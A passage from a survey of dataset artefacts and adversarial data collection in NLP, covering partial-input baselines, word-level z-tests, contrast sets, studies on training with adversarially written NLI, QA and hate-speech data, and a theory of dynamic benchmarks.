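Without nouns in the test sentences, BERT kept 72% of its lead over chance on MNLI, while RoBERTa kept 26% in round 1, 17% in round 2 and none in round 3. Shuffling the words of the test sentences also brought RoBERTa close to chance, at 33.8% to 36.0%. Talman and colleagues conclude that Adversarial NLI has fewer artefacts, but consider the 57.6% in round 1 a sign that some remain. That figure is hard to interpret because the test sentences were intact and RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about nouns in its earlier training.

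The comparison also favors Adversarial NLI more than it appears to. Judging by the numbers of words deleted, nouns make up about 52% of the words in the eight classes tested in round 1, 41% in round 3 and 33% in MNLI. Removing them therefore destroys more of a Wikipedia passage than of a typical MNLI sentence. Some of the damaged MNLI pairs also still make sense. In one that BERT got right, the premise becomes "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". "Not all" and "every single" are enough to suggest a contradiction, and a model that uses this contrast is doing part of the intended task.

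In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated the test with eight large language models. With nouns removed, systems that answered without reasoning first, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of their lead over chance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. To examine whether the models had memorised MNLI, the researchers searched the public training data for one model family. They found the premises of 72% of Adversarial NLI's round 1 examples and 21% of MNLI examples, so memorising the source texts should have helped more on Adversarial NLI.

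To separate the effect of cues from that of the passages, the researchers had two other language models write new hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences. For some, the models followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For others, the instructions ruled out well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After human checks, 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free examples remained. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the cue-free ones. When they removed function words such as "not" instead, the advantage reversed. Because both styles started from the same kind of premise, this comparison is better evidence than the original one that MNLI's way of writing hypotheses leaves usable cues.

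### Single words

The tests so far show that cues exist but do not identify them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a test for individual words. They assume that in a test of language understanding, no word should predict the label by itself, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence, so they treat any word that does as an artefact.

To test a word, one counts the *n* times it appears and the share *p* of those appearances that have a particular label. If *p*₀ is the share expected for an uninformative word, then

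*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

For example, suppose a word occurs in 400 sentences of a balanced three-label dataset and 180 of those sentences are negative. An uninformative word would appear in about 133 negative sentences, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The actual count is about 46.7 higher, so *z* is about 4.95.

A *z* this high would be convincing for a word chosen in advance, but testing thousands of words will produce some large values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested. With the 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, the threshold is about 4.96, and the word in the example falls just below it. In a dataset with 10,000 distinct words, the threshold would be about 4.75, and the same word would count as an artefact.

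Dataset size matters even more. If 45% of a word's sentences are negative, *z* is 1.6 for 40 sentences and 15.7 for 4,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes a bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a two-label task, in which a writer thinks of positive and negative examples containing "amazing" equally often but discards a share *r* of the negative ones and starts again. The share of positive examples becomes 1/(2 − *r*), or about 56% if *r* is 0.2, however many examples the writer produces. A fair comparison between a small adversarial round and a dataset the size of SNLI therefore needs samples of equal size.

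The expected share *p*₀ also has to match the label's share in the dataset. Only 17% of the usable round 1 training sentences in DynaSent are negative. With that share as *p*₀, a word that appears in 400 sentences, 180 of them negative, would have a *z* of about 14.5 instead of 4.95.

In SNLI, the test flags many common words with only a mild bias. "For" and "to" have the highest *z* for neutral, which fits the purpose clauses that workers added to neutral hypotheses, and "there" has the highest for entailment. A ranking by conditional probability alone would put such words far below "nobody". To check whether models pick up these milder biases, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words instead of sentence pairs. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* than for the 50 with the lowest. These inputs are very unnatural,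 so the effect could differ in full sentences.

They also tested a form of adversarial filtering that keeps only the SNLI examples a model found ambiguous during training. The remaining examples had far fewer flagged words than a random sample of SNLI of the same size. So filtering can reduce word cues on a large scale, although it can also reverse particular cues, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out.

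*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs by how strongly they predict a label. The score gives extra weight to frequent pairs, but uses the logarithm of the frequency so that very common pairs don't dominate. The 15 highest-ranked pairs for contradiction all had a conditional probability above 0.85. With the usual version of the score, which omits the logarithm, the top 15 included only one explicitly negative pair, "nobody is".

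Changing who writes the examples doesn't remove word cues either. In *WANLI* (2022), an NLI dataset written jointly by crowdworkers and the language model GPT-3, "not" and "no" still correlate with particular labels. New correlations also appear for words such as "second" and "was", and these are harder to explain.

### What could replace a partial input in sentiment analysis

A sentiment model reads one sentence, so the test of hiding the premise doesn't apply. The *z*-test can be run on single sentences, but it will also flag words that express sentiment. Gardner and colleagues accept "amazing" as a useful clue for classifying film reviews and object to it only in a test of whether a model understands how sentences convey sentiment.

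Anyone looking for artefacts in sentiment data has to separate genuine sentiment words like "awful" from spurious ones like "said". *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) partly automates this. People first label a small set of words as genuine or spurious. The method then computes numerical features for each word by comparing closely matched sentences, and trains a classifier to sort the remaining words.

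A bag-of-words model, which uses word counts but ignores word order, could serve the same purpose as the hypothesis-only model. It can't distinguish "They were wrong, it was great" from "It was great, they were wrong". If it nearly matched a full model, the dataset would rarely require an understanding of how words combine. A simple count based on a sentiment lexicon, a fixed list of positive and negative words, would be a better baseline than chance, since real sentiment words should help. This count learns nothing from the dataset, so if the bag-of-words model scored much higher, that would suggest it had learned other cues. Some of these would be legitimate, such as "cold" in restaurant reviews, so people would still have to inspect the words.

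For DynaSent's second round, one could also predict a sentence's label from the prompt that the worker edited. If workers usually turned praise into criticism, the finished sentences would keep much of the vocabulary of positive reviews, and a model could learn to associate that vocabulary with a negative label. High accuracy would not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because a lightly edited prompt may legitimately keep its original sentiment. For the unprompted sentences, a model that reads only the first five words would be a more direct test, because it would catch openings such as "They said it would be".

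Ideally, these tests should cover held-out parts of the training data as well as the test sets. The target model scores at chance on DynaSent's test sets by design, so cues that it used may look harmless there even if they are common in the training data.

Nobody appears to have published any of these tests on DynaSent. Potts and colleagues compared sentence lengths and vocabulary, and made sure that star ratings did not predict the labels in the first round's test set. But they reported no results for a bag-of-words model, a lexicon or the prompts, so we don't know whether DynaSent contains fewer word-level cues than ordinary review data.

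Such tests have exposed shortcuts in another single-text task, detecting machine-written text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examined ten sets of scientific documents from benchmarks for this task. A logistic regression on surface features unrelated to content matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. In the sets taken from the preprint site arXiv, the strongest cue was whitespace left over from how the human documents had been collected. Some detectors couldn't use this cue because they split text into units that don't represent the whitespace. The paper recommends publishing the score of a surface-feature test with every dataset, which would take little work for sentiment data.

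### What a low or high score leaves open

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a hypothesis-only model scores low on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by planting an artefact in SNLI that neither sentence reveals alone. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and each pair of code words identified a label.

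| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. A model that sees both code words can get every example right without understanding either sentence.

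They then found a weaker version of the problem in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The new model correctly chose contradiction, probably because people near a camera in SNLI's photo captions are often smiling. This is partly knowledge about the world, but the model was guessing without the rest of the caption.

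Other cues may come from the text that researchers supply. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) looks for them in fact-checking datasets, in the evidence attached to claims labeled "not enough information". A test that uses only the claim would miss them.

A high hypothesis-only score can mislead too, because a model that could ignore the premise may still use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had got right and edited the premises to change the correct label, leaving the hypotheses the same. In one example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field, and became an entailment when they moved the scene to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise and repeated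 the old label would get every edited example wrong.

RoBERTa got about 73% of these examples right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, while a bag-of-words model that saw both sentences got only 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premises, despite training on a dataset full of hypothesis cues. But the paper's title is a little too reassuring, because RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and the researchers think strong artefacts explain some of its confident mistakes.

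*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to benchmarks where a model must find the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves a suspected cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. In the same way, editing the premises in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI could show how much RoBERTa's scores on those rounds depended on the hypotheses.

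### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of editing into a general method. Experts take an example from a test set and make small changes that usually alter the correct label. Most of the original wording stays, along with any artefacts in it, so a model that relies on those artefacts should give the old answer. The main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

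The researchers deliberately kept models out of the editing. They argue that people who see a model's predictions will concentrate on that model's peculiarities, which is the main risk of adversarial collection. Contrast sets can therefore check an adversarial test set without depending on the target model. They are also fairly quick to make. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

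"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and its consistency was 59.0%.

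The film reviews may have been an easier test because of how people edited them. In one review, "copious" gags became "hilarious" ones, and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience became one that "creates a deep connection". A model that only counts positive and negative words could label the edited review correctly. *Competency Problems* supports this, since its word test found about as many artefacts in the edited reviews as in the originals. In the edited BoolQ questions, almost all of the artefacts had disappeared.

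The difference may come from how often an edit changes the label. In theory, under strong assumptions, a word stops predicting the label if half the edits that involve it change the label. The typical rate in BoolQ was 43%, but every IMDB edit changed the label. If every "great" becomes "awful" when the label changes from positive to negative, both words predict the label as well as before.

A contrast set for DynaSent should therefore keep the sentiment words and change the words around them so that the label changes. For example, "They said it would be great, but they were wrong" could become "They said it would be great, and they were right". The set should also include edits that don't change the label, so that a model can't succeed by assuming that every edit does. Even then, a good score would show only that the model handles the changes the experts thought of. Gardner, Basmova and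 colleagues say that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", because no one can write every possible variation of a sentence.

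## Training on the data, after one round and after many

Models trained on adversarial data usually do better on other adversarial data. There is much less evidence that they rely less on shortcuts or do better on ordinary text from other sources. Training only on fooling examples can make them worse.

The first experiments, from 2019 and 2020, mostly measured how much scores rose when researchers added adversarial data to a training set. Later work added a randomised comparison with standard collection, a study that ran for 20 rounds and a mathematical theory of repeated rounds. All the experiments on human-written text used BERT, RoBERTa or similar models, which researchers had to fine-tune on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Current language models can attempt the same tasks from instructions alone, so the size of each gain is now mainly of historical interest, though the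 reasons one training set worked better than another may still apply.

### Replacing ordinary NLI examples

A model may improve after researchers add adversarial examples simply because it has more data. Nie and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the training set the same size. They trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MNLI, about 943,000 examples, and a second on the same data with about 17% of the examples replaced by training data from Adversarial NLI.

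| Accuracy on development sets (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Same size, with Adversarial NLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data, including for SNLI and MNLI. The scores support this for the adversarial sets, where accuracy rose by 9 to 25 points. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI barely changed, so the safer conclusion is that a model can do without 17% of its ordinary examples. Results were similar in a smaller version of the experiment, where accuracy fell 0.2 points on SNLI and rose 0.5 on MNLI.

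The gains also carried over poorly from one round to the next. BERT scored 28.8% on the round 3 test set after training on SNLI and MNLI. Adding data from the first two adversarial rounds raised this to 33.4%, about the same as guessing, and adding the round 3 data raised it to 46.1%. The earlier rounds may have helped so little partly because round 3 introduced new kinds of text, such as fiction and court transcripts.

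Tests designed to expose particular shortcuts can show whether the models still relied on them. SNLI-Hard contains the SNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Some of the NLI stress tests target reliance on negation or on words shared by the two sentences, and others test specific skills. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy when trained with and without the adversarial data. Where a test offers a choice of MNLI genres, the figures are for those seen in training.

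| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | The same plus Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |

Nie and colleagues write that the adversarial data is particularly useful for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap. RoBERTa did far better on negation and word overlap than the older models in the original stress-test paper, but it did equally well without the adversarial data. The improvement on SNLI-Hard since 2018, from 72.7% to over 84%, also came from the newer model, not the adversarial data.

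The clear gains were in two skills, handling antonyms and numerical reasoning. Numerical reasoning improved by 18.5 points, probably because writers used it often. A linguist found it in 38% of the round 1 development examples and 32% of the round 2 examples. RoBERTa seems to have learned what the writers tested it on, while its use of the old cues stayed about the same.

### Question answering and hate speech

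In question answering, Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost nearly 11 points on ordinary SQuAD questions when it was trained only on questions written to fool RoBERTa. But training on adversarial questions raised BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by more than 20 points on part of DROP, a reading benchmark that often requires arithmetic or counting. DROP was also collected with a model in the loop, so this is further evidence that adversarial training improves scores on adversarial tests.

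The adversarial questions seem to make one shortcut less useful. A model can often answer a SQuAD question by finding the part of the passage that repeats the question's words. The longest run of words shared by the question and the passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Workers also saw an instruction on the writing page to avoid words from the paragraph, so writing against a model may not be the only cause of the lower overlap. Less overlap in the training data makes word matching less useful during training, but a model trained on that data may still use the shortcut.

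Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, reported a much larger gain on an outside test. They first trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote entries to trick it, and the researchers trained a new model after each of four rounds. On HateCheck, which tests specific abilities that a hate speech detector should have, accuracy rose from 60% in round 1 to 95% in round 4.

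Adversarial writing was only one of several changes that could explain this. Half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were small edits that reversed the label, for example by changing the target of an insult from a minority to "the local council". Annotators made these edits without a model. The edits are contrast sets used as training data, and they weaken cues directly because most of the same words appear under both labels. In round 2, annotators also received a list of 22 types of difficult content from earlier research, and HateCheck may well test some of the same types.

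The new entries also followed a single definition of hate, while the older datasets used very different labelling schemes, so a model could gain many points just by learning the new definition. Vidgen and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote the same number of entries without a model, so they could not measure how much each change contributed.

They found a practical way to keep a small adversarial set from being outweighed by a large older one, by repeating it in the training data. Before training each new target model, they used the development sets to choose how many copies of each round's data to include. For the round 3 target, they used 100 copies of the round 2 training data, or about 800,000 entries, more than the 11 original datasets combined.

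Repetition also created new artefacts. In round 2, some annotators reused a template that named an identity and added a negative attribute, partly to cover many identities and partly to exploit a weakness as often as possible. Models could learn these entries easily, and the researchers banned templates from then on. Round 2 scores were high but dropped when the researchers held out some annotators' work from training. About half of each final test set therefore came from annotators whose writing was not in the training data.

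### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial and standard data collection in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong.

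The researchers then built three training sets for each model to separate the effect of trying to fool it from the effect of succeeding. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three chosen at random from the same five, and the third included three random questions about that passage from the standard group. The three BERT sets therefore had the same number of questions about any given passage, and each had about 11,300 in total. The ELECTRA sets followed the same design and had about 14,600 questions each.

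The next table gives RoBERTa's scores after training on each of the BERT sets. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The first three tests are the *Beat the AI* development sets, and the other 12 come from a shared task on how well question-answering models handle unfamiliar data.

| Exact match (%) | Fooling questions only | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
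|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| RACE (school exams) | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
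| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| RelationExtraction (facts about entities) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TextbookQA (science textbooks) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| SearchQA (quiz show) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| **Average of the last 12** | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

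On the three adversarial sets, training on fooling questions beat training on standard questions by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (The paper's text gives the last two as 9.3 and 6.2.) The advantage depended on the model. BERT gained only 1.9 points on the set written against RoBERTa and 0.6 on the set written against BERT, and it lost 5.0 on the set written against BiDAF.

Training on fooling questions gave a better score than training on standard ones on only one of the 12 other tests, DROP. RoBERTa's average was nearly six points lower with fooling questions than with standard ones, and the gap would be larger without DROP. With a random sample of the adversarial questions, its average was only 1.3 points lower than with standard questions. The ELECTRA sets gave the same order but smaller differences, with averages of 43.4 for fooling questions, 45.0 for random adversarial questions and 45.6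 for standard ones.

Mixing in ordinary data did not fully solve the problem. After training only on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 tests. Adding the BERT group's fooling questions lowered the average to 42.2. Adding the random adversarial questions instead of the fooling ones raised it from 46.6 to 47.0, and adding the standard ones raised it to 47.7.

### Why fooling examples alone did badly

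Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Trying changes what people ask, and keeping only the successes changes the data further. In the BERT development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the fooling set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers learned not to ask for them, and the selection removed most of the date questions that were left. A new model trained only on the fooling questions would see few examples of a skill that ordinary tests require.

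Some questions changed in stranger ways. One worker asked for "the number in the passage that is one digit less than the largest number". Validators removed most questions like this, but some remain in the data.

Wrong answers in the training data may also have hurt performance. Only about 20% of the questions went to validators, although the researchers dropped all the work of anyone who made too many mistakes. Writers facing a model earned their bonus whenever its answer differed enough from theirs, even if no one had confirmed that theirs was right. A wrong label can make a model's correct answer look like a mistake, so the fooling set probably contained more label errors than the random sample did. Training on a fully validated fooling set would have shown how much this mattered, but Kaushik and colleagues did not do that.

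Nie and colleagues found the opposite in Adversarial NLI. Confirmed model errors were much better training data than unchecked examples, and in the later rounds models trained only on unchecked examples performed no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Adversarial NLI's test examples are all confirmed errors, so models trained on confirmed errors had learned from the same kind of example.

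Kaushik and colleagues also found that training RoBERTa only on questions that had fooled BERT helped slightly on other such questions but hurt on a random sample of questions from the same writers. On held-out questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 49.2 after this training and 48.0 after training on random adversarial questions. On the random sample, the scores were 64.9 and 70.3.

If the goal is a generally useful model, this is a reason to keep the failed attempts, as Potts and colleagues did for DynaSent. Training Model 1 on a mixture of old and new data worked better than fine-tuning Model 0 on the new sentences alone, which also fits this pattern.

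### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised study covered a single round with fixed target models. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefits would take longer to appear. To test this, they trained models on the hypotheses from their three groups of writers, who faced no model, a fixed model or an updated one. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round.

After each round, the researchers took the same RoBERTa model, already trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and trained it further on all the data one group had produced so far. They did this with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,000 expert-written examples about the same passages. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 of these examples and five other researchers wrote the other 320, all without a model in the loop.

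Training on standard data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. The gains then levelled off, while adversarial data continued to improve accuracy. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the standard data, which implies about 79% for the standard data. The data written against the fixed model came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The standard data gave the lowest accuracy even though slightly more of it had passed validation.

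The hypotheses written against the updated model were more varied and more complex. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 in the standard data, and samples of equal size contained about 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300. Sentence structure became more complex over the rounds in this group but hardly changed in the other two. The researchers think this kind of data is hard to learn from in small amounts and more useful in large ones, which would explain why the standard data gave better results at first.

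ALBERT also benefited, although it had no part in the collection. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% after training on the standard data, 84.6% with the data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with the data written against the updated model. The 2.7-point gap between the updated-model data and the standard data is about half the gap for RoBERTa, so some of RoBERTa's gain was probably specific to RoBERTa.

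Each example written against the updated model cost about twice as much as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues argue that these examples were still better value, because the standard data had stopped helping much. But a project with money for only a few rounds would have done better with standard data, which gave higher accuracy in the early rounds.

The final model was still almost nine points below the human accuracy of 93.2%, despite having about 700 training examples on every passage. Outside those passages, all three groups' models scored about the same as the model they had started from, both on MNLI's unfamiliar genres and on HANS, a set of examples designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. So even 20 rounds gave no sign that the model had become less dependent on word overlap in general, although the collected data contained less of that cue.

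### How far the two studies conflict

Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study found that adversarial data usually hurt performance, while Wallace and colleagues' 20-round study found that it eventually worked better than standard data. The two disagree much less when one compares similar conditions. In the 20-round study, adversarial data worked better on new examples about the training passages but made no difference on other text, where the randomised study also found no general benefit. Standard data also worked better in the early rounds of the 20-round study, and the randomised study had only one round.

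Adversarial data lowered performance on other datasets in the randomised study but not in the 20-round study. The choice of training examples may explain much of this difference. Wallace and colleagues kept every hypothesis that passed validation, whether or not it had fooled the model. The closest equivalent in the randomised study is the random sample of adversarial questions, which lowered RoBERTa's scores by only 1.3 points on average, or 0.7 when the researchers added it to the ordinary data. The large losses came from training only on questions that had fooled the model. Wallace and colleagues also checked every label and started from a model already trained on around a million ordinary NLI examples.

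The randomised study also had much less data per passage. Its BERT training sets had about three questions for each passage, while a single round of the 20-round study had 55 hypotheses per passage before validation. Adversarial data might therefore help on a wide range of text if researchers could collect enough of it. Covering the 2,080 passages in the first round of Adversarial NLI as densely as the ten passages in the 20-round study would take about 1.4 million validated examples, or roughly $1.4 million at Kiela and colleagues' estimated price. A model might need far fewer examples per passage because it could learn skills that apply to all of them, but neither study tested this.

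The expert test set is another reason for caution. The people who wrote it wanted it to be challenging, and some of them study spurious correlations, so it may resemble adversarial writing more than ordinary text does. Still, the same ranking appeared on a validation set that combined held-out examples from all three groups.

### A theory of repeated rounds

Both studies leave open whether a model would keep improving if the rounds continued. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies this question with a mathematical model that has the following steps.

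1. Researchers train a classifier on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of that data wrong.
2. Annotators find all the examples in the world that this classifier gets wrong, in their natural proportions.
3. The next training set combines the original data with the errors of every classifier so far, usually in equal parts.
4. At the end, the classifiers vote on each example, and the majority decides.

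The theory assumes unlimited samples from each part of the data. It also assumes, at first, that every label is correct and that some classifier of the available kind could label every example correctly. Real conditions are less favorable, which makes the theory's negative results more worrying. Its one pessimistic assumption is that training never guarantees an error below ε. Shirali and colleagues want to get well below ε because even a small number of errors can include the cases that matter most in practice.

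If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. No two classifiers would be wrong about the same example, so the majority would always be right.

When ε is above zero, three rounds still help. Suppose the original data represents the world perfectly. The first classifier's errors make up half of the second training set. Since the second classifier gets at most ε of the whole set wrong, it can repeat at most 2ε of those errors. The first classifier was wrong on at most ε of all examples, so both are wrong on at most

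2ε × ε = 2ε².

A majority vote of three classifiers can be wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same example. Adding the limits on how often each pair is wrong together gives a maximum error of 11ε². With an ε of 1%, the vote would be wrong at most 0.11% of the time. With an ε of 10%, the maximum is 11%, so the guarantee is no better than the first classifier's.

More rounds do not improve the guarantee much. Shirali and colleagues prove that the majority vote can still be wrong on ε²/8 of all examples, regardless of the number of rounds or how researchers weight the data and the votes. A classifier can forget what earlier rounds taught it because every round adds a part to the training set, so each part counts for less. With ten equal parts and an error target ε of 10%, a classifier can get one part completely wrong and still meet the target.

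### A small case

The proof can be illustrated with 800 equally common examples, numbered 1 to 800, and an ε of 10%. Each classifier gets 20 of them wrong, always including example 1.

| Classifier | Examples it gets wrong | Share of its training set it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 20 | 2.5% |
| Second | 1 and 21 to 39 | 3.75% |
| Third | 1 and 40 to 58 | 4.2% |
| Twentieth | 1 and 363 to 381 | 4.9% |

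The third classifier's training set, for instance, has three equal parts. The classifier gets 20 of the 800 original examples wrong (2.5%), along with one of the first classifier's 20 errors (5%) and one of the second's 20 (5%). Its average error rate across the three parts is about 4.2%, well within the 10% allowed.

Annotators report 20 errors in every round, and example 1 is always one of them. It therefore never makes up more than 5% of the training set, so a classifier can always get it wrong and still have low training error. From the third round on, the majority vote is right about everything except example 1, so its error stays at 1 in 800, or 0.125%.

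The sequence can continue after round 20 by reusing old classifiers. If the twenty-first is the same as the first, it repeats all of the first one's errors, but these now make up only 1/21 of the training set. Its error on the whole set is about 9.4%, still below 10%.

This does not contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw up to round 20. The vote in the example stalls at an error of 0.125%, while their best model was wrong on 15.6% of the expert test, so it had plenty of room to improve before reaching a limit of this kind. The theorem also proves only that a bad sequence can occur. Another sequence with the same ε could keep improving.

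The two papers also define a round differently. In the theory, annotators find every error in one round, whereas in the experiment they wrote 550 hypotheses per round, which left many of the model's weaknesses for later rounds. Wallace and colleagues also tested the newest model alone rather than a vote among all 20. Their results and the theory could both be right if progress continues while annotators are finding new kinds of error and slows after that. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off.

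To see whether bad sequences are common, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on a set of small images and on 50,000 SNLI examples. They used only examples that a base classifier had labeled correctly, so that zero error was possible, and gave more weight to each new classifier's mistakes. The majority vote's error fell at first and then stalled above zero on both datasets. On SNLI, runs that looked more like the theoretical bad case by round 6 tended to end with a higher error (a correlation of 0.68). The simulations included no newly written examples and used networks that were tiny by the standards of the time, so they are weak evidence about what human writers would achieve.

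### Label noise and hierarchical designs

Incorrect or arbitrary labels make the theoretical results worse. Suppose 5% of examples have random labels, which no classifier can predict, and ε is 1%. The first classifier will be wrong on half of the randomly labeled examples, or 2.5% of the total, and on at most another 1% elsewhere. At least 71% of the errors that annotators return will then be randomly labeled examples. When these errors make up half of the next training set, the share of randomly labeled examples rises from 5% to at least 38%. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can remain a large part of the data for several rounds, which makes the classifiers less sensitive to everything else.

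Validators can remove many of these examples before training. Wallace and colleagues validated every hypothesis, so this problem should have affected their data much less. The calculation applies more to projects that train on every disagreement between writer and model without checking the labels.

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design that raises the limit on progress. Researchers run three rounds as before and combine the three classifiers by majority vote. Annotators then look for the combined classifier's errors, which go into the starting data for another three rounds. After a third group of three rounds, researchers combine the three groups' classifiers by another majority vote. The groups have to run one after another because teams working in parallel might find the same weaknesses.

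With perfectly representative starting data, this design's error is at most 543ε³. When ε is 1%, that is about 0.05%, half the 0.11% guaranteed by three ordinary rounds. Because the constant is large, this guarantee is the better one only when ε is below about 2%. In the worst case, the design's error is at least ε³/2.

The hierarchical design needs nine rounds of writing, and a third level would need 27, more than any of the experiments have run. Shirali and colleagues also consider using annotators' feedback to change the classifier directly. This is similar to boosting, which builds a strong classifier from a series of weaker ones. It could in theory reduce the error to zero, but the versions they examine are either too slow or require calculations over every possible example.

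## Comparing models on a test set written against one of them

Suppose models A and B each get 100 of the same 1,000 examples wrong, and they share 60 of those errors. Both models are 90% accurate. If researchers build a test set from the 100 examples that fool A, then A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If B had been the target, the scores would have been reversed, so neither result shows which model is better.

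On a test set made of A's failures, another model's score depends only on how many of those failures it repeats:

score = 1 − (failures shared with A) / (failures of A).

Examples that A gets right and the other model gets wrong never enter the test set. The table adds two more models, C and D. C is a version of A with half of A's mistakes corrected and no new ones. D makes twice as many mistakes as A, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's.

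| Model | Failures among 1,000 | Shared with A | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| D | 200 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

D is the worst of the four models and has the highest score on A's failures.

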